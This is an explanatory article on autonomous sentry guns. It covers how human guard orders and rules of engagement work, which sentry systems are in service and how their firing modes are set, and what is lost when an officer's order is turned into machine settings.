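# Autonomous sentry robots: how their rules of engagement are set, checked and changed

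## Standing orders, rules of engagement and the robot sentry

A sentry robot is a fixed, armed machine that detects and tracks intruders in an assigned area and can fire on them, with or without human approval. Warships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades. Land versions, usually a machine gun on a motorised mount beside a border or a perimeter fence, reached military service in the 2000s. A sentry robot spends nearly all its time waiting, as a human sentry does, and its response to an intruder depends on instructions that people wrote beforehand. Armies learned to write such instructions long before sentry robots existed.

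### What a human sentry's orders contain

A US soldier on guard works under two kinds of order. General orders are the same at every post. The US Department of the Army's *Guard Duty* (2017), the Army's manual on the subject, has three of them, and every guard learns them by heart: guard everything inside the post and leave only when relieved; obey the special orders; and report violations, emergencies and anything the instructions do not cover to the commander of the relief, the non-commissioned officer in charge of that shift. (The Navy and the Marine Corps teach a longer list of eleven, to much the same effect.)

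Special orders apply to a single post. The commanding officer issues them to set the post's boundaries, the hours for challenging strangers, how the guard carries the weapon, and the conditions for using force. For a soldier at a barracks gate, they fill in details. They matter far more for lookouts in a combat zone or hostile territory, where the general orders may not be practical, and a sentry gun on a contested border is more like a lookout than a barracks guard.

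Special orders also go out of date, and the Department of the Army expects commanders to review them often. A commander can add one for a fixed period. Guards can learn of a change in writing or by word of mouth. For example, a guard who finds a hole in the fence of an ammunition dump tells the commander of the relief and then the next guard, who watches that stretch until someone mends it. In the guard-duty task sheet of the Virginia Defense Force, a state volunteer force, the first step, before walking the post or challenging anyone, is "Receive order changes, if any". The commander of the relief has to make sure that guards understand their orders before they take up the post, and in one of the Army's posting drills he asks them directly.

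When a guard sees someone approaching at night, the guard calls "Halt!" at about thirty steps, from a hidden position if possible, and asks who is there. The guard calls one person forward to where they can be seen clearly, stops them again, and murmurs the first half of a password. The right reply helps, but it does not by itself entitle anyone to pass, and an identity card is better. If doubt remains, the guard detains the person and calls the commander of the relief.

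If the stranger keeps coming, the guard follows a series of steps the Army calls escalation of force. They begin with signals (flags, spotlights, lasers, flares) and may go on to warning shots, disabling shots and finally deadly ones. Soldiers should try the less forceful steps first when time and circumstances permit. The steps do not limit self-defence, so a guard under fire need not work through them in order.

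The Department of the Army acknowledges at the start of its manual that nobody can foresee every situation, so it relies heavily on the "sound judgment" of guards. The orders are full of terms that only a person on the spot can apply, such as "suspicious", "misleading", "necessary" force and "reasonable doubt". No annex describes a suspicious walk, so the guard has to recognise one from a lifetime of watching people walk.

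When a guard's own judgment isn't enough, the guard can call someone. Marines learn to call the corporal of the guard in any case their instructions do not cover. This lets whoever writes the orders leave gaps in them, because a guard who meets a gap has something safe to do.

### Rules of engagement, and what stands above and below them

The conditions for using force at a post are set above the guard commander, in rules of engagement (ROE). These are directives from a competent authority on when, where, how and against whom force may be used. The official US definition, given in *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for military lawyers, is a little narrower and covers the circumstances and limits under which US forces will start or continue combat with other forces they meet. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written for the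 forces of any country, extends the term to where a force may position itself and which of its capabilities it may use. It also notes that the rules are lawful commands in some countries and guidance in others.

ROE mix law with policy. A government may forbid its troops to do something legal because it fears provoking a neighbour or looking bad on television. *Rules of Engagement* lists, as one of their purposes, conveying national policy to field commanders who may be unable to reach higher authority when they have to decide. The guard at the fence has orders for a similar reason, on a smaller scale.

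Cole and colleagues explain that missions and tasks are assigned through operations orders, not ROE, and that tactical instructions do not belong in ROE either. For example, a rule of engagement can allow a unit to fire warning shots, but the instruction to guard a particular depot has to come from an operations order, and someone closer to the scene decides where to put the gun.

Authority passes from law to the ROE, then to the commander's order, and then to the instruction at a single post. An imaginary ammunition depot on an overseas base shows what each level adds.

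| Level | Who sets it | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Law | States, through treaties, custom and national legislation | No deliberate attack on civilians who take no part in the fighting |
| Rules of engagement | The government and senior commanders | Deadly force to protect people, never to protect property alone |
| Commander's order | The officer who has the mission | Guard the depot until the end of the month |
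| Instruction at the post | The officer responsible for the guard | After dark, challenge anyone within 100 metres of the north fence; no shots toward the road |

Each level can narrow the limits set above it but cannot widen them. Cole and colleagues mention governments that tolerate less incidental harm to civilians than the law would allow. In the US system, according to *Rules of Engagement*, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules. Commanders further down may tighten them for a particular mission but must report upward when they do. They need approval from a combatant commander (typically the senior officer for a whole region), the Secretary or the President to loosen the rules by allowing a weapon or tactic that the standing rules hold back.

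Self-defence is partly outside this scheme. US rules never limit a commander's right and obligation to defend the unit, although the commander may limit what individual soldiers do in their own defence. US commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, without asking first, unless someone has restricted it. On land inside US territory, a separate set of rules, the standing rules for the use of force, covers homeland defence and support to civil authorities, so identical depots in Texas and overseas could be guarded under different rules.

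It is hard to turn law into rules that soldiers can follow, even when the soldiers are human. Carswell observed in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that treaty and customary law does not translate easily into coherent operational guidance and rules of engagement (ROE). Much of the text of the US ROE is secret, and troops seldom see the full rules. They carry a pocket card that summarizes the rules, and a human sentry fills in the rest from training and common sense.

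### Standing orders and single commands

A standing order is an instruction that stays in force, without being repeated, until it expires or someone with authority changes it. General orders, special orders and standing rules of engagement are all standing orders in this sense. A special order may last only a week, while the current US standing rules of engagement date from 2005.

When an officer at a roadblock sees a truck coming and says, "Stop that truck," the command applies only to that truck and ends once it has stopped. A standing order, such as "Stop every truck after dark," applies to trucks its author has not seen. One of them will be an ambulance, and the author may have written an exception for ambulances or may have trusted the soldiers at the roadblock to recognise one and act sensibly.

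A standing order effectively moves a decision earlier, to a time when the people making it know less about the case. This is tolerable with human sentries because whoever writes the order decides only what should generally happen to people at the fence, and the sentry then decides what to do about each person who comes.

### The same task with a machine

The Department of the Army already allows remote cameras and unmanned sensors to replace part, but not all, of a guard force. A sentry robot adds a weapon to the sensors. Its cameras, thermal imagers, radar or ground sensors detect something moving. Tracking software follows it, so that a man who passes behind a bush keeps the same track instead of being recorded as a new arrival. Decision software compares the track with the area, hours and target profile set for the machine. The target profile is the set of sensor readings that the machine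 treats as a target. A motorised mount aims the gun, and the robot may also have a loudspeaker and a spotlight. A cable or radio link carries pictures to an operator, who may be in a nearby bunker or a control room many kilometres away, and carries the operator's commands back.

Another setting, the firing mode, determines how much the robot does before a person must act. Suppose a man walks toward the depot's north fence at two in the morning with something long over his shoulder.

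In watch mode, the system marks a person it detects on the operator's screen, sounds an alert and records. The gun stays on safe. To have the person challenged, the operator has to send a patrol.

In warning mode, when a person crosses a line 100 metres out, the robot turns on its spotlight and plays a recorded order to halt over its loudspeaker. The gun does not fire, whether the person stops, runs or keeps walking because they don't understand the language.

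In operator-approved fire, the robot keeps its gun aimed at the target, such as a man carrying a long object, and sends a request to the operator's screen. The operator tries to work out whether the object is a rifle or a shovel. Military writers call this arrangement having a "human in the loop" because a person must authorise each engagement, meaning each use of force against a particular target. If the operator has fallen asleep or someone has cut the cable, the gun does not fire.

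In the last mode, the gun fires by itself when the conditions in its settings are met. Here, the track has the size and heat of a person, it is inside the zone after dark, and it is still advancing ten seconds after the warning. If an operator is watching and can stop the gun, this is operator-supervised fire, or "human on the loop". If that operator is asleep, the man is killed, whereas under operator-approved fire he would have been spared. If the cable is cut, the outcome depends on whether the designers made the gun hold fire or carry on when it loses contact. Without a supervisor, the settings alone determine whether the gun fires.

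The hardware was the same in all four cases, which is why "autonomous" describes a mode of use as much as a machine. The US Defense Department applies the term to a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Because this definition depends on what the weapon can do, it can cover a gun whose owners never switch on its automatic mode and still have a person approve every shot. The maker of one South Korean model says that all its customers have set it up this way. A passer-by would therefore learn much more about the danger from knowing a gun's current mode and who can change it than from knowing that the gun is "autonomous".

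When the gun fires by itself, nobody makes the second decision, about the particular person approaching that night, so the standing order is the only judgment left. Every word like "suspicious" in the human sentry's orders has to be replaced with something a sensor can measure, or dropped. The call to the corporal of the guard is also dropped unless a programmer puts it back. Decision software produces a result for every track, whether it is a raider, a drunken cook returning to base or a child chasing a goat, and "stop and fetch a person" is a possible result only if somebody included it.

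The other difficulty is that the order is easy to change. A human sentry who is told at midnight to shoot instead of warn gets that order from someone in the chain of command, and can ask what it means or who approved it, or refuse. On the depot's gun, the same change could be one setting, and the camera, software and target profile that were good enough for playing a recorded warning would then be used to select whom to kill. Does anything else have to change before the setting does, and who has to agree to the change?

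## The sentry guns in service and who fires them

Who fires a sentry gun in service depends on how its maker connected the operator to the trigger. Makers publish little about this, and the armies that own the guns mostly keep quiet. Much of what outsiders know comes from trade shows, company spokesmen and journalists reporting on both. A demonstration can show that a gun has an automatic mode, but outsiders usually learn whether an army uses that mode only after an incident or when an officer talks.

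### Two American prototypes

In the mid-1980s Robot Defence Systems, a company in Thornton, Colorado, built the PROWLER (Programmable Robot Observer With Logical Enemy Response), a six-wheeled vehicle that looked like a miniature tank and carried two M60 machine guns and a grenade launcher. PROWLER never left the experimental stage and the company went out of business, so nobody had to decide in practice who would fire the guns.

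The US Navy's ROBART III is much better documented. *An automated security response robot*, a 1998 paper by its engineers Ciccimaro, Everett and colleagues, describes how it drives through unfamiliar buildings looking for intruders. A camera detects movement by comparing brightness along three lines of the picture, and a collar of eight infrared detectors covers the directions in which the camera isn't pointing. The gun has six barrels and runs on compressed air released through a modified dishwasher valve. It shoots simulated tranquilliser darts, plastic bullets or steel ball bearings, all of which the engineers classed as non-lethal.

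The gun can run under manual or automatic control without modification, and the operator chooses between them before it starts tracking someone. Under manual control, the operator watches the video, steers a red laser dot onto the target with a joystick, and decides whether to fire. Under automatic control, the robot fires once it has stayed locked on the same target for a preset time and its other sensors have confirmed an intruder. These conditions establish that someone is there, but not who it is.

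### South Korea's SGR-A1

The demilitarized zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas is about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide, and thousands of South Korean soldiers guard its southern side. In 2003 the government began paying for a robot to take over some of their work. Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's defence subsidiary, developed the SGR-A1 (some reports write SGR-1) with Korea University and other partners. A defence ministry official said the aim was to hand guard and observation duty at the front to a robot system. At the launch, an industry ministry official justified the robot on the grounds that the army expected to have fewer soldiers in the coming years (UPI, 2006).

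The robot stands about 1.2 metres tall, weighs 117 kilograms and costs roughly $200,000. It has a thermal camera, separate cameras for watching, tracking and zooming in, and a laser that measures distance. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007), published soon after the launch, describes pattern-recognition software that is supposed to distinguish people from animals and other objects. The software has to do this often, because decades without human visitors have turned the DMZ into a nature reserve.

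Officials said in 2006 that the robot could see about four kilometres by day and two by night. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, an essay in favour of such guns, gave somewhat shorter distances and put the machine gun's range at 800 metres. On the officials' figures, and with nothing blocking the view, a lone person walking straight toward the gun in daylight would be visible for more than half an hour before coming into range, giving an operator ample time to look. Velez-Green's military case for automatic fire concerns snipers and waves of attackers who arrive at several places at once.

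When someone approaches, the SGR-A1 plays a challenge and waits for a spoken access code, which voice-recognition software checks. If the right code doesn't come soon, the available responses are an alarm, rubber bullets, or lethal fire from a machine gun or a 40-millimetre grenade launcher. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border*, citing the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, described the rubber bullets as a warning. An operator can override the robot and talk to the person through its microphone and loudspeaker. The robot's software can also recognise some gestures of surrender, such as raised hands.

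According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any human in the DMZ as an enemy, so the code matters far more with it than a password does with a human guard. He defends this programming, arguing that no civilians live there and most North Korean refugees travel through China instead. But StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, reported that most of the people the South detects and warns off in the zone are North Koreans trying to escape. If that is right, the strangers the gun detects are typically refugees who have no way of knowing the code.

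Reports disagree about whether the SGR-A1 can go through this routine and shoot without an operator. Velez-Green, who is inclined to think it can, lists the evidence. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told the engineers' institute IEEE that a human, not the robot, "should" make the final decision about shooting. A California Polytechnic State University report for the US Office of Naval Research described a fully automatic mode as well as one in which a soldier fires the gun. The roboticist Ronald Arkin also said the gun had an autonomous function, as did the BBC, NBC, *The Atlantic* and other outlets.

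Samsung Techwin has denied more than once that its sentry robots can fire on their own. In 2007 *Popular Science* reported the company's claim that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

None of this is conclusive. Velez-Green takes Yoo's "should" to imply that the robot could decide, but an engineer whose robot had no automatic mode might have chosen the same word. The report for the Office of Naval Research is more direct, though Velez-Green doesn't explain how its writers knew. The many news reports add little if they were repeating one another. Velez-Green also argues that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad press about killer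 robots on the border. If so, their denial is weak evidence too. He concludes that nobody outside can be sure, and nothing published since seems to have settled it. Samsung may have built a prototype with an automatic mode, then locked that mode or left it out of the army's version. That would fit most of the statements on both sides, but it is a guess.

The evidence about how soldiers used the robot is better. Army Technology, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, described a trial that began in June 2010 at a guard post in the central sector of the DMZ. The robot alerted a command centre, and an operator tried to identify the intruder over the audio and video link. If that failed, the operator could order the robot to open fire. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no obvious reason to understate this one's autonomy, also wrote that the gun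 fires if a human grants the command. It called the robot a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon.

The number of SGR-A1s deployed is secret. In 2006 the army planned to post hundreds along the border and at other installations from late 2007. According to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), South Korea halted plans to replace guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test, because the sensors failed to detect people trying to cross. Human guards can make up for sensors that miss an intruder, but before the same sensors were allowed to fire a gun, they would also have to reliably avoid targeting the wrong people. Velez-Green wrote that several units were reportedly operating by 2015.

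### The Super aEgis II and its customers' choices

DoDAAM, another South Korean company, has been much more open about automatic fire. It showed its Super aEgis II turret at a robot fair in 2010, where reporters examined it. New Atlas' *South Korea's autonomous robot gun turrets* described a fully autonomous mode and a manual mode with more human involvement. The turret weighs 140 kilograms and usually carries a 12.7-millimetre machine gun, though DoDAAM also offered a grenade launcher and surface-to-air missiles. A cable or wireless link connects it to headquarters.

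According to StrategyPage, the sentry gun's sensors can pick out a person three kilometres away in daylight, but its machine gun is effective to about two. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* credited the gun with both detecting and firing at people up to three kilometres away. The loudspeaker carries as far as the daytime sensors, so people beyond the machine gun's effective range can hear it.

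Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) reported that engineers added a password to the Super aEgis II to calm fears that the gun would open fire without warning. Someone must enter the password to unlock the system. StrategyPage described numerous features that prevent accidental firing and said DoDAAM can modify most of them at a customer's request, so that the software fires the machine gun after a detection.

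The Super aEgis II has an automatic mode, but DoDAAM says none of its customers uses it. That claim is hard for an outsider to check, since the customers include armies and the guards of military sites in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. It does fit StrategyPage's description of normal practice, in which one operator in a bunker or building looks after several guns. The system alerts the operator, who checks what the sensors have found (usually an animal) and decides whether to shoot. StrategyPage couldn't establish whether a Super aEgis II had ever hit a person while in automatic mode.

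The best evidence of which mode is in use comes from a reported failure of a Super aEgis II in early May 2020. North Korean soldiers hit a South Korean guard post with four heavy machine-gun bullets, apparently by accident, and South Korean troops fired about 30 rounds back. According to StrategyPage, operators also tried to use the sentry gun by remote control, but it did not fire, which the South Koreans blamed on a "system problem". StrategyPage speculated that the sensors may have found nobody to shoot at. If the account is right, the gun needed a person's command to fire even when the post was under fire.

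Only StrategyPage gives this account, though, and its article dates the gun's introduction to 2015, five years after New Atlas saw it. StrategyPage also places most of the guns on the DMZ, while IEEE Spectrum mentions only reported tests there.

### Sentry Tech on the Gaza fence

Israel's Sentry Tech has a much longer public record of shooting people than either Korean gun. The Israeli army began installing it along the Gaza border fence in 2007 and completed the first system in late spring 2008, at a cost of about $4 million. Its Hebrew nickname means "sees-fires". Small armoured posts stand a few hundred metres apart, each with a heavy machine gun under a protective dome. Cameras, ground sensors, radar, aircraft and drones supply the pictures. Fibre-optic cable connects the guns to an operator's station and a command centre, and one soldier can operate them.

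Sentry Tech can find a target and keep the gun aimed at it, but a soldier has to give the command to fire and needs authorisation before a lethal shot. Israeli sources described the procedure as complex but said it could be completed in less than two minutes. Someone walking quickly covers about 170 metres in two minutes. The guns cover a strip nearly 1,500 metres deep, so the delay usually matters little if the army spots the person early, but it matters much more if the person is already at the fence.

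Soldiers have shot dozens of people with the system. The first reported killing appears to date from December 2008, during Operation Cast Lead, the Israeli offensive in Gaza. The same Israeli sources said the guns mostly fire warning shots, when they fire at all, because people often turn back when they see the dome open.

Press reports and legal scholarship establish the casualties fairly well. The description of the approval procedure comes from the side that operates the guns. It gives an upper limit on how long approval takes, but not what the approving officer sees or how often the officer refuses. Even so, Sentry Tech is good evidence that an army can run a line of robotic guns for years with a person firing each one.

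### The Bullfrog and the move to shooting at drones

Since about 2024, cheap attack drones have given armies a new reason to buy guns that aim themselves. Shooting down a $35,000 drone with a $4 million missile costs the defender far more than the attacker, and a person with a machine gun has trouble hitting a small, fast target. Allen Control Systems, a company in Austin, Texas, sells a robotic mount called the Bullfrog that uses computer vision and motors to aim an ordinary machine gun.

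In July 2026 the company announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen the Bullfrog for its light air-defence system, which is carried on two small off-road vehicles and until now has relied mainly on jamming. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reported that the Army and Navy already use it. TechSpot put the initial prototype contract at $6.2 million. In December 2025 the Army had awarded a contract worth up to $4.5 million to study fitting the mount to five common combat vehicles, according to Il Giornale's *Il “cannone robot” dei Marines contro gli sciami di droni*. Fitting it to those vehicles would extend its use well beyond air defence at a fixed site.

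A Bullfrog on a vehicle works much like a sentry robot. It detects, identifies and follows a target, aims, and presents the result to an operator for approval. It isn't a sentry robot in the strict sense, because it moves and its official targets are in the air. TechSpot pointed to footage published by the company in which the gun switches from targets in the air to targets on the ground.

The company responded to press coverage by saying that the Bullfrog can identify and target people but cannot engage them without human oversight. It said "robust software protections" prevent fully autonomous engagement of "designated targets, including human combatants". This assurance is more specific than the one Samsung Techwin gave in 2010. It did not say there whether the company or a customer can switch the protections off, or what record a change would leave. "Oversight" is also looser than "approval"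 and could include fire that an operator only supervises. TechSpot describes the operator as authorising each shot, and no report so far contradicts that.

### Ukraine's turrets and position-holding robots

Ukraine has gone further in automating fire against drones. In May 2025, Ukrainian developers presented Sky Sentinel, a turret with a heavy machine gun and radar, which had reportedly shot down an Iranian-designed Shahed drone without human input. Each turret costs about $150,000, and a small town would need 10 to 30 of them.

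When the targets are people, the reports describe something closer to remote control. The Ukrainian arms maker Frontline Robotics builds the Buria, a turret with a 40-millimetre automatic grenade launcher. Ukrainian troops first placed it in fixed, hidden positions, like a sentry gun. They now also bolt it to ground robots and send it to stop small groups of Russian soldiers who slip through gaps in the front line. News Anyway, relaying an interview in *Business Insider*, wrote that the turret goes toward Russian positions "autonomously", but in the same article Mykyta Rozhkov, the company's chief business development officer, says that two operators drive it from 20 to 50 kilometres away.

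According to the report, the Buria can also operate autonomously for up to 48 hours and store data on as many as 256 targets. The 48 hours may well refer to how long it can run without attention rather than to how it selects targets. Neither Rozhkov nor the article says who approves each shot, though the operators who drive the vehicle presumably also fire the launcher. They depend on a radio link across tens of kilometres of battlefield, and a force that often loses such links will be tempted to let the machine operate without them.

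One competitor to the Buria is the Droid NW 40, a ground robot from DevDroid with the same class of grenade launcher. Ukraine's defence ministry approved it on 23 December, according to News Anyway. DevDroid's head of research says it lets soldiers attack with powerful weapons from a distance. Ukrainian ground robots have carried out tens of thousands of missions in 2026, mostly to move supplies and evacuate people. But Rozhkov says the ultimate aim of his company, Frontline Robotics, is to defend areas "without humans". He also says the company makes small changes to its products up to 20 times a month, so even a careful description of how a Buria works may soon be out of date.

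### Approval as a setting

On most of these guns, the machine does nearly everything leading up to a shot, and the operator gives the signal to fire. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) recommends asking which tasks a machine performs by itself instead of whether it is autonomous overall. For a sentry gun, the most important task is giving the signal to fire, and on several models software controls whether the gun waits for a person to do so.

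ROBART III's operator selected automatic fire before tracking began. DoDAAM adjusts its safeguards to suit the buyer, and Allen Control Systems describes its own protection as software. The SGR-A1 might have a safeguard that software can't override, depending on how the key lock in Samsung's account is wired. If the firing current runs through the lock, no program can fire the gun until somebody turns the key. But if the lock only sends its position to a computer, a programmer can make the computer ignore it.

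Approval enforced by software is still worth having. An army can put a password on the setting, limit who knows it and punish anyone who changes it without permission. A technician with a wiring diagram can bypass a physical switch too, but has to visit the gun and add a wire that an inspector can find afterwards. A new software setting could reach every gun on a network within seconds, and the guns would look the same from across the fence.

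The means of stopping a gun vary in the same way. Velez-Green describes a "soft kill", in which the operator sends a stop signal over a cable or radio, and a "hard kill", a shut-off on the machine itself. If the link fails, only the hard kill works, and someone has to walk up to the gun to use it while the gun is firing at the wrong people.

Militaries accept automatic fire when there is no time to ask an operator. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems, such as the US Navy's Aegis, that can fire under supervision at incoming missiles, rockets and similar threats. No public report clearly shows one of the guns in this section shooting a person without an operator's command, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the armies concerned would be slow to announce it. In the table, "automatic" means any mode in which the gun fires without waiting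 for an operator, whether or not someone is watching.

| System | User | Possible firing modes | Mode reported in use | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROWLER | None (experimental) | Unclear | None | Thin; brief historical accounts |
| ROBART III | US Navy laboratory | Operator fires, or automatic; non-lethal weapons only | Prototype only | Good on modes; the engineers' own paper |
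| SGR-A1 | South Korea; numbers secret | Warning and operator-approved; automatic disputed | Operator orders fire (2010 trial) | Contradictory on modes; fair on the trial |
| Super aEgis II | South Korea, United Arab Emirates, Qatar | Operator-approved or automatic | Operator-approved | Good on modes; actual use rests on the maker and StrategyPage |
| Sentry Tech | Israel | Tracks by itself; operator fires | Operator fires after authorisation | Fair to good on casualties; Israeli sources only on the procedure |
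| Bullfrog | US Army and Navy; Marine Corps prototype | Operator-approved; maker says software blocks fully autonomous fire on people | Operator-approved | Mostly the maker's statements |
| Sky Sentinel | Ukraine | Automatic, against drones | Automatic, against drones | Press reports of its unveiling |
| Buria | Ukraine | Remote operation; others unclear | Operators drive it from afar; approval of shots unclear | Maker's interview, at second hand |
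| Droid NW 40 | Ukraine | Unclear | Unclear | Press report of official approval |

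## How rules of engagement become settings in a machine

Suppose a government puts a sentry robot at a small border post in the mountains, during a ceasefire that neither side much trusts. A ditch marks the border, and a farm track crosses it on a short bridge. South of the ditch are 200 metres of open ground, then a wire fence, then the post. The post is invented, and so is the order that its officer writes for the night guard:

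> Until the end of November, hold the ground between the ditch and the wire. Nobody comes across from the north at night. Warn them off first. If they keep coming and look dangerous, stop them, by shooting if you have to. Watch out for our own patrols coming home. If in doubt, wake me.

A sergeant could give this rule to a guard as it is, but someone has to turn it into settings before the gun can use it. In either case, someone well above the officer must allow the shooting first.

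### Who drafts the rules, and who can change them

Cole and colleagues recommend a procedure in which operations officers, assisted mainly by a legal adviser, lead a planning cell that drafts the rules of engagement while the rest of the staff work on the operation plan. The government then approves the draft, unless an organisation such as the UN runs the force, in which case that organisation's governing body approves it. US staffs divide the work in much the same way.

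Drafting rules of engagement (ROE) mostly means filling in blanks. The Sanremo handbook lists many numbered rules, nearly all single sentences ending in "is permitted" or "is prohibited", with the word SPECIFY wherever the drafters must supply a place, a group or a distance. Every set of ROE needs rules on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, protecting others, warnings and carrying weapons, even if the rule chosen is a ban. A mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a rule on using force to accomplish it, and one in an armed conflict needs rules on hostile forces and neutrals as well. The drafters then compare the set with the tasks in the operations order and fill any gaps.

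For the border post, the drafters would probably start from rule 57E. It permits force, up to and including deadly force, against specified units that have entered a specified area and "failed to depart when warned". (Rule 57D leaves out the warning.) Who the rule covers depends on how the drafters fill in the blank for units. Writing "armed persons" instead of "persons" would exclude shepherds, at least on paper. Whatever they write, the law still applies, and a civilian doesn't become a lawful target by entering the area.

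Drafters also have to decide what applies when the rules don't mention an action. Cole and colleagues take a restrictive approach, in which a commander must assume there is no authority for such an action, except in self-defence. The US standing rules instead tend to permit whatever nobody has restricted. A sentry gun also needs a default for arrivals that its settings don't cover. The restrictive approach is easy to apply, since the gun holds fire. Copying the US approach into software would be reckless, because it depends on a commander who notices when a case is strange.

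A senior commander can withhold some rules in the ROE, which then apply only once that commander releases them, for one case or for a stated period, area or mission. On a sentry gun, the equivalent would be a firing mode that operators can see on the menu but can't select until the commander releases it.

Commanders who think their rules are unsuitable or unclear must ask for a change or an explanation at once. Under the Sanremo procedure, the commander sends a request that explains why the new rule is necessary and what will happen without it. Higher headquarters authorises or refuses it, and the commander then sends the force an implementation message, perhaps with extra restrictions. Every message repeats the full list of rules in force, so a unit needs to keep only the latest one. (US commanders ask for "supplemental measures" in a broadly similar way.)

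In a sample exchange given by Cole and colleagues, a naval force enforcing sanctions asks for two additions to its rules of engagement: permission to use force against anyone interfering with the mission, and permission to enter a neighbouring country's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. Headquarters grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending.

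The sample reply contains a mistake. Its opening paragraph authorises rule 20C, which was already in force, but the list below it contains 20D, the rule the commander had asked for. An officer would see within seconds what headquarters meant. Software would change nothing if it took its settings from the paragraph, but would allow a new use of deadly force if it took them from the list. It would not catch the contradiction unless a programmer had included a check for it.

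### Rules about conduct and rules about status

A military lawyer would read the officer's phrase "look dangerous" and think of the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack, while hostile intent is the threat of an imminent one, and either can justify force in self-defence. The US standing rules use both terms and add that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

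Hostile intent is harder to recognize than a hostile act, which is usually obvious. Cole and colleagues require both a capability and an intention to attack. Soldiers must reasonably believe, from everything they know at the time, that an attack is imminent. Their handbook lists possible signs, including aiming a weapon, closing to within its range, and ignoring a warning. It also states that there is "no checklist of indicators that will conclusively determine hostile intent", but the settings of a gun that fires by itself are such a checklist.

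Soldiers who aren't sure whether someone is a threat can call out, signal, put a barrier in the way or fire a warning shot, and see how the person reacts. A ship can change course to see whether the other vessel keeps to an attack profile. A warning gives people a chance to leave, and the guard learns something from their reaction. If a man apologises but keeps walking for a few more steps, the guard learns a good deal from the apology, while the gun at the post would register only the steps.

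In an armed conflict, a government can also declare a force hostile. Troops may then attack its members because they belong to it, whatever they are doing at the time. Rule 30A in the Sanremo handbook has blanks for the area and the enemy nation whose combatants are declared hostile. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting can also be declared hostile because of their conduct. Medical personnel, chaplains and anyone out of the fight because of wounds or surrender remain protected.

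If an enemy soldier fell asleep beside the ditch at the border post, a rule based on conduct would give the guard no reason to shoot him, but a rule based on status would allow it. Neither rule allows force against a farmer until he aims a rifle at the post, and then the rule based on conduct does.

Rules based on a target's status suit machines when that status shows up in a signal, because nobody has to guess at intentions. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979. It lay on the sea floor, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when it detected a particular type of submarine sound. There were no civilians at that depth, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thinks the risk of hitting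 the wrong target was extremely low.

An enemy soldier and a shepherd give off about the same heat. A camera may pick out a uniform in daylight at close range, if the person is wearing one. Conduct isn't much easier to judge, since a sentry gun can measure how someone moves but not why. Whether the government chooses a rule based on identity or on conduct, the people who set up the gun will have to write it in terms of stand-ins such as position, speed and shape.

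### Free, tight and hold

Armed forces also use weapons control status, a short way of telling shooters how sure they must be before firing. It comes from air defence, but ground troops use it too.

| Status | What the shooter may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order |

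The choice between weapons free and weapons tight determines whether crews may fire on unidentified targets. A commander can switch a whole sector between them with a single word over the radio, because crews already have separate criteria for what counts as friendly or hostile. The order doesn't change those criteria or suspend the other rules.

Nearly everything that crosses the ditch at night starts as an unknown. On weapons free, the gun would treat all of it as a possible target unless something marked it as friendly. On weapons tight, it would need positive evidence of an enemy. Its sensors can seldom provide that in the dark, so it would rarely fire. Weapons hold is close to watch mode, except that a soldier on weapons hold still has the right of self-defence and can recognise an attack. The gun can respond to an attack only if someone has described attacks in its settings.

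### The border order as eight conditions

A staff officer now rewrites the order for the gun. It may fire a five-round burst when all of these conditions hold:

1. The date is no later than 30 November, and the time is between 18:00 and 06:00.
2. The track came from the north and is now between the ditch and the wire.
3. It has the size and heat of a person or a vehicle.
4. No friendly radio beacon answers the gun's signal.
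5. The gun has played its recorded warning, and 20 seconds have passed since the recording began.
6. The track has come at least 10 metres closer to the post since then.
7. The software has detected a long object carried by the person, or the track is a vehicle moving faster than 30 kilometres an hour.
8. The operator has approved the shot or, in automatic mode, has not pressed "stop".

Each of these comes from something the officer wrote, and none is unreasonable. The table shows what is lost when the officer's instructions become machine settings.

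| Element of the rule | The officer's words | Setting | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | "nobody", "look dangerous", "our own patrols" | Target profile and friendly beacon | Who the person is and what they want |
| Where | "between the ditch and the wire" | Lines on a digital map | Why someone has crossed a line |
| When | "until the end of November", "at night" | Dates and hours | Whether it is dark, and whether the ceasefire has collapsed or become a peace |
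| Warning | "warn them off first" | Recording and timer | Whether anyone heard or understood |
| Force | "by shooting if you have to" | Choice of weapon and number of rounds | Finding the least force that would do, and knowing when to stop |
| Approval | "if in doubt, wake me" | Firing mode | Doubt |

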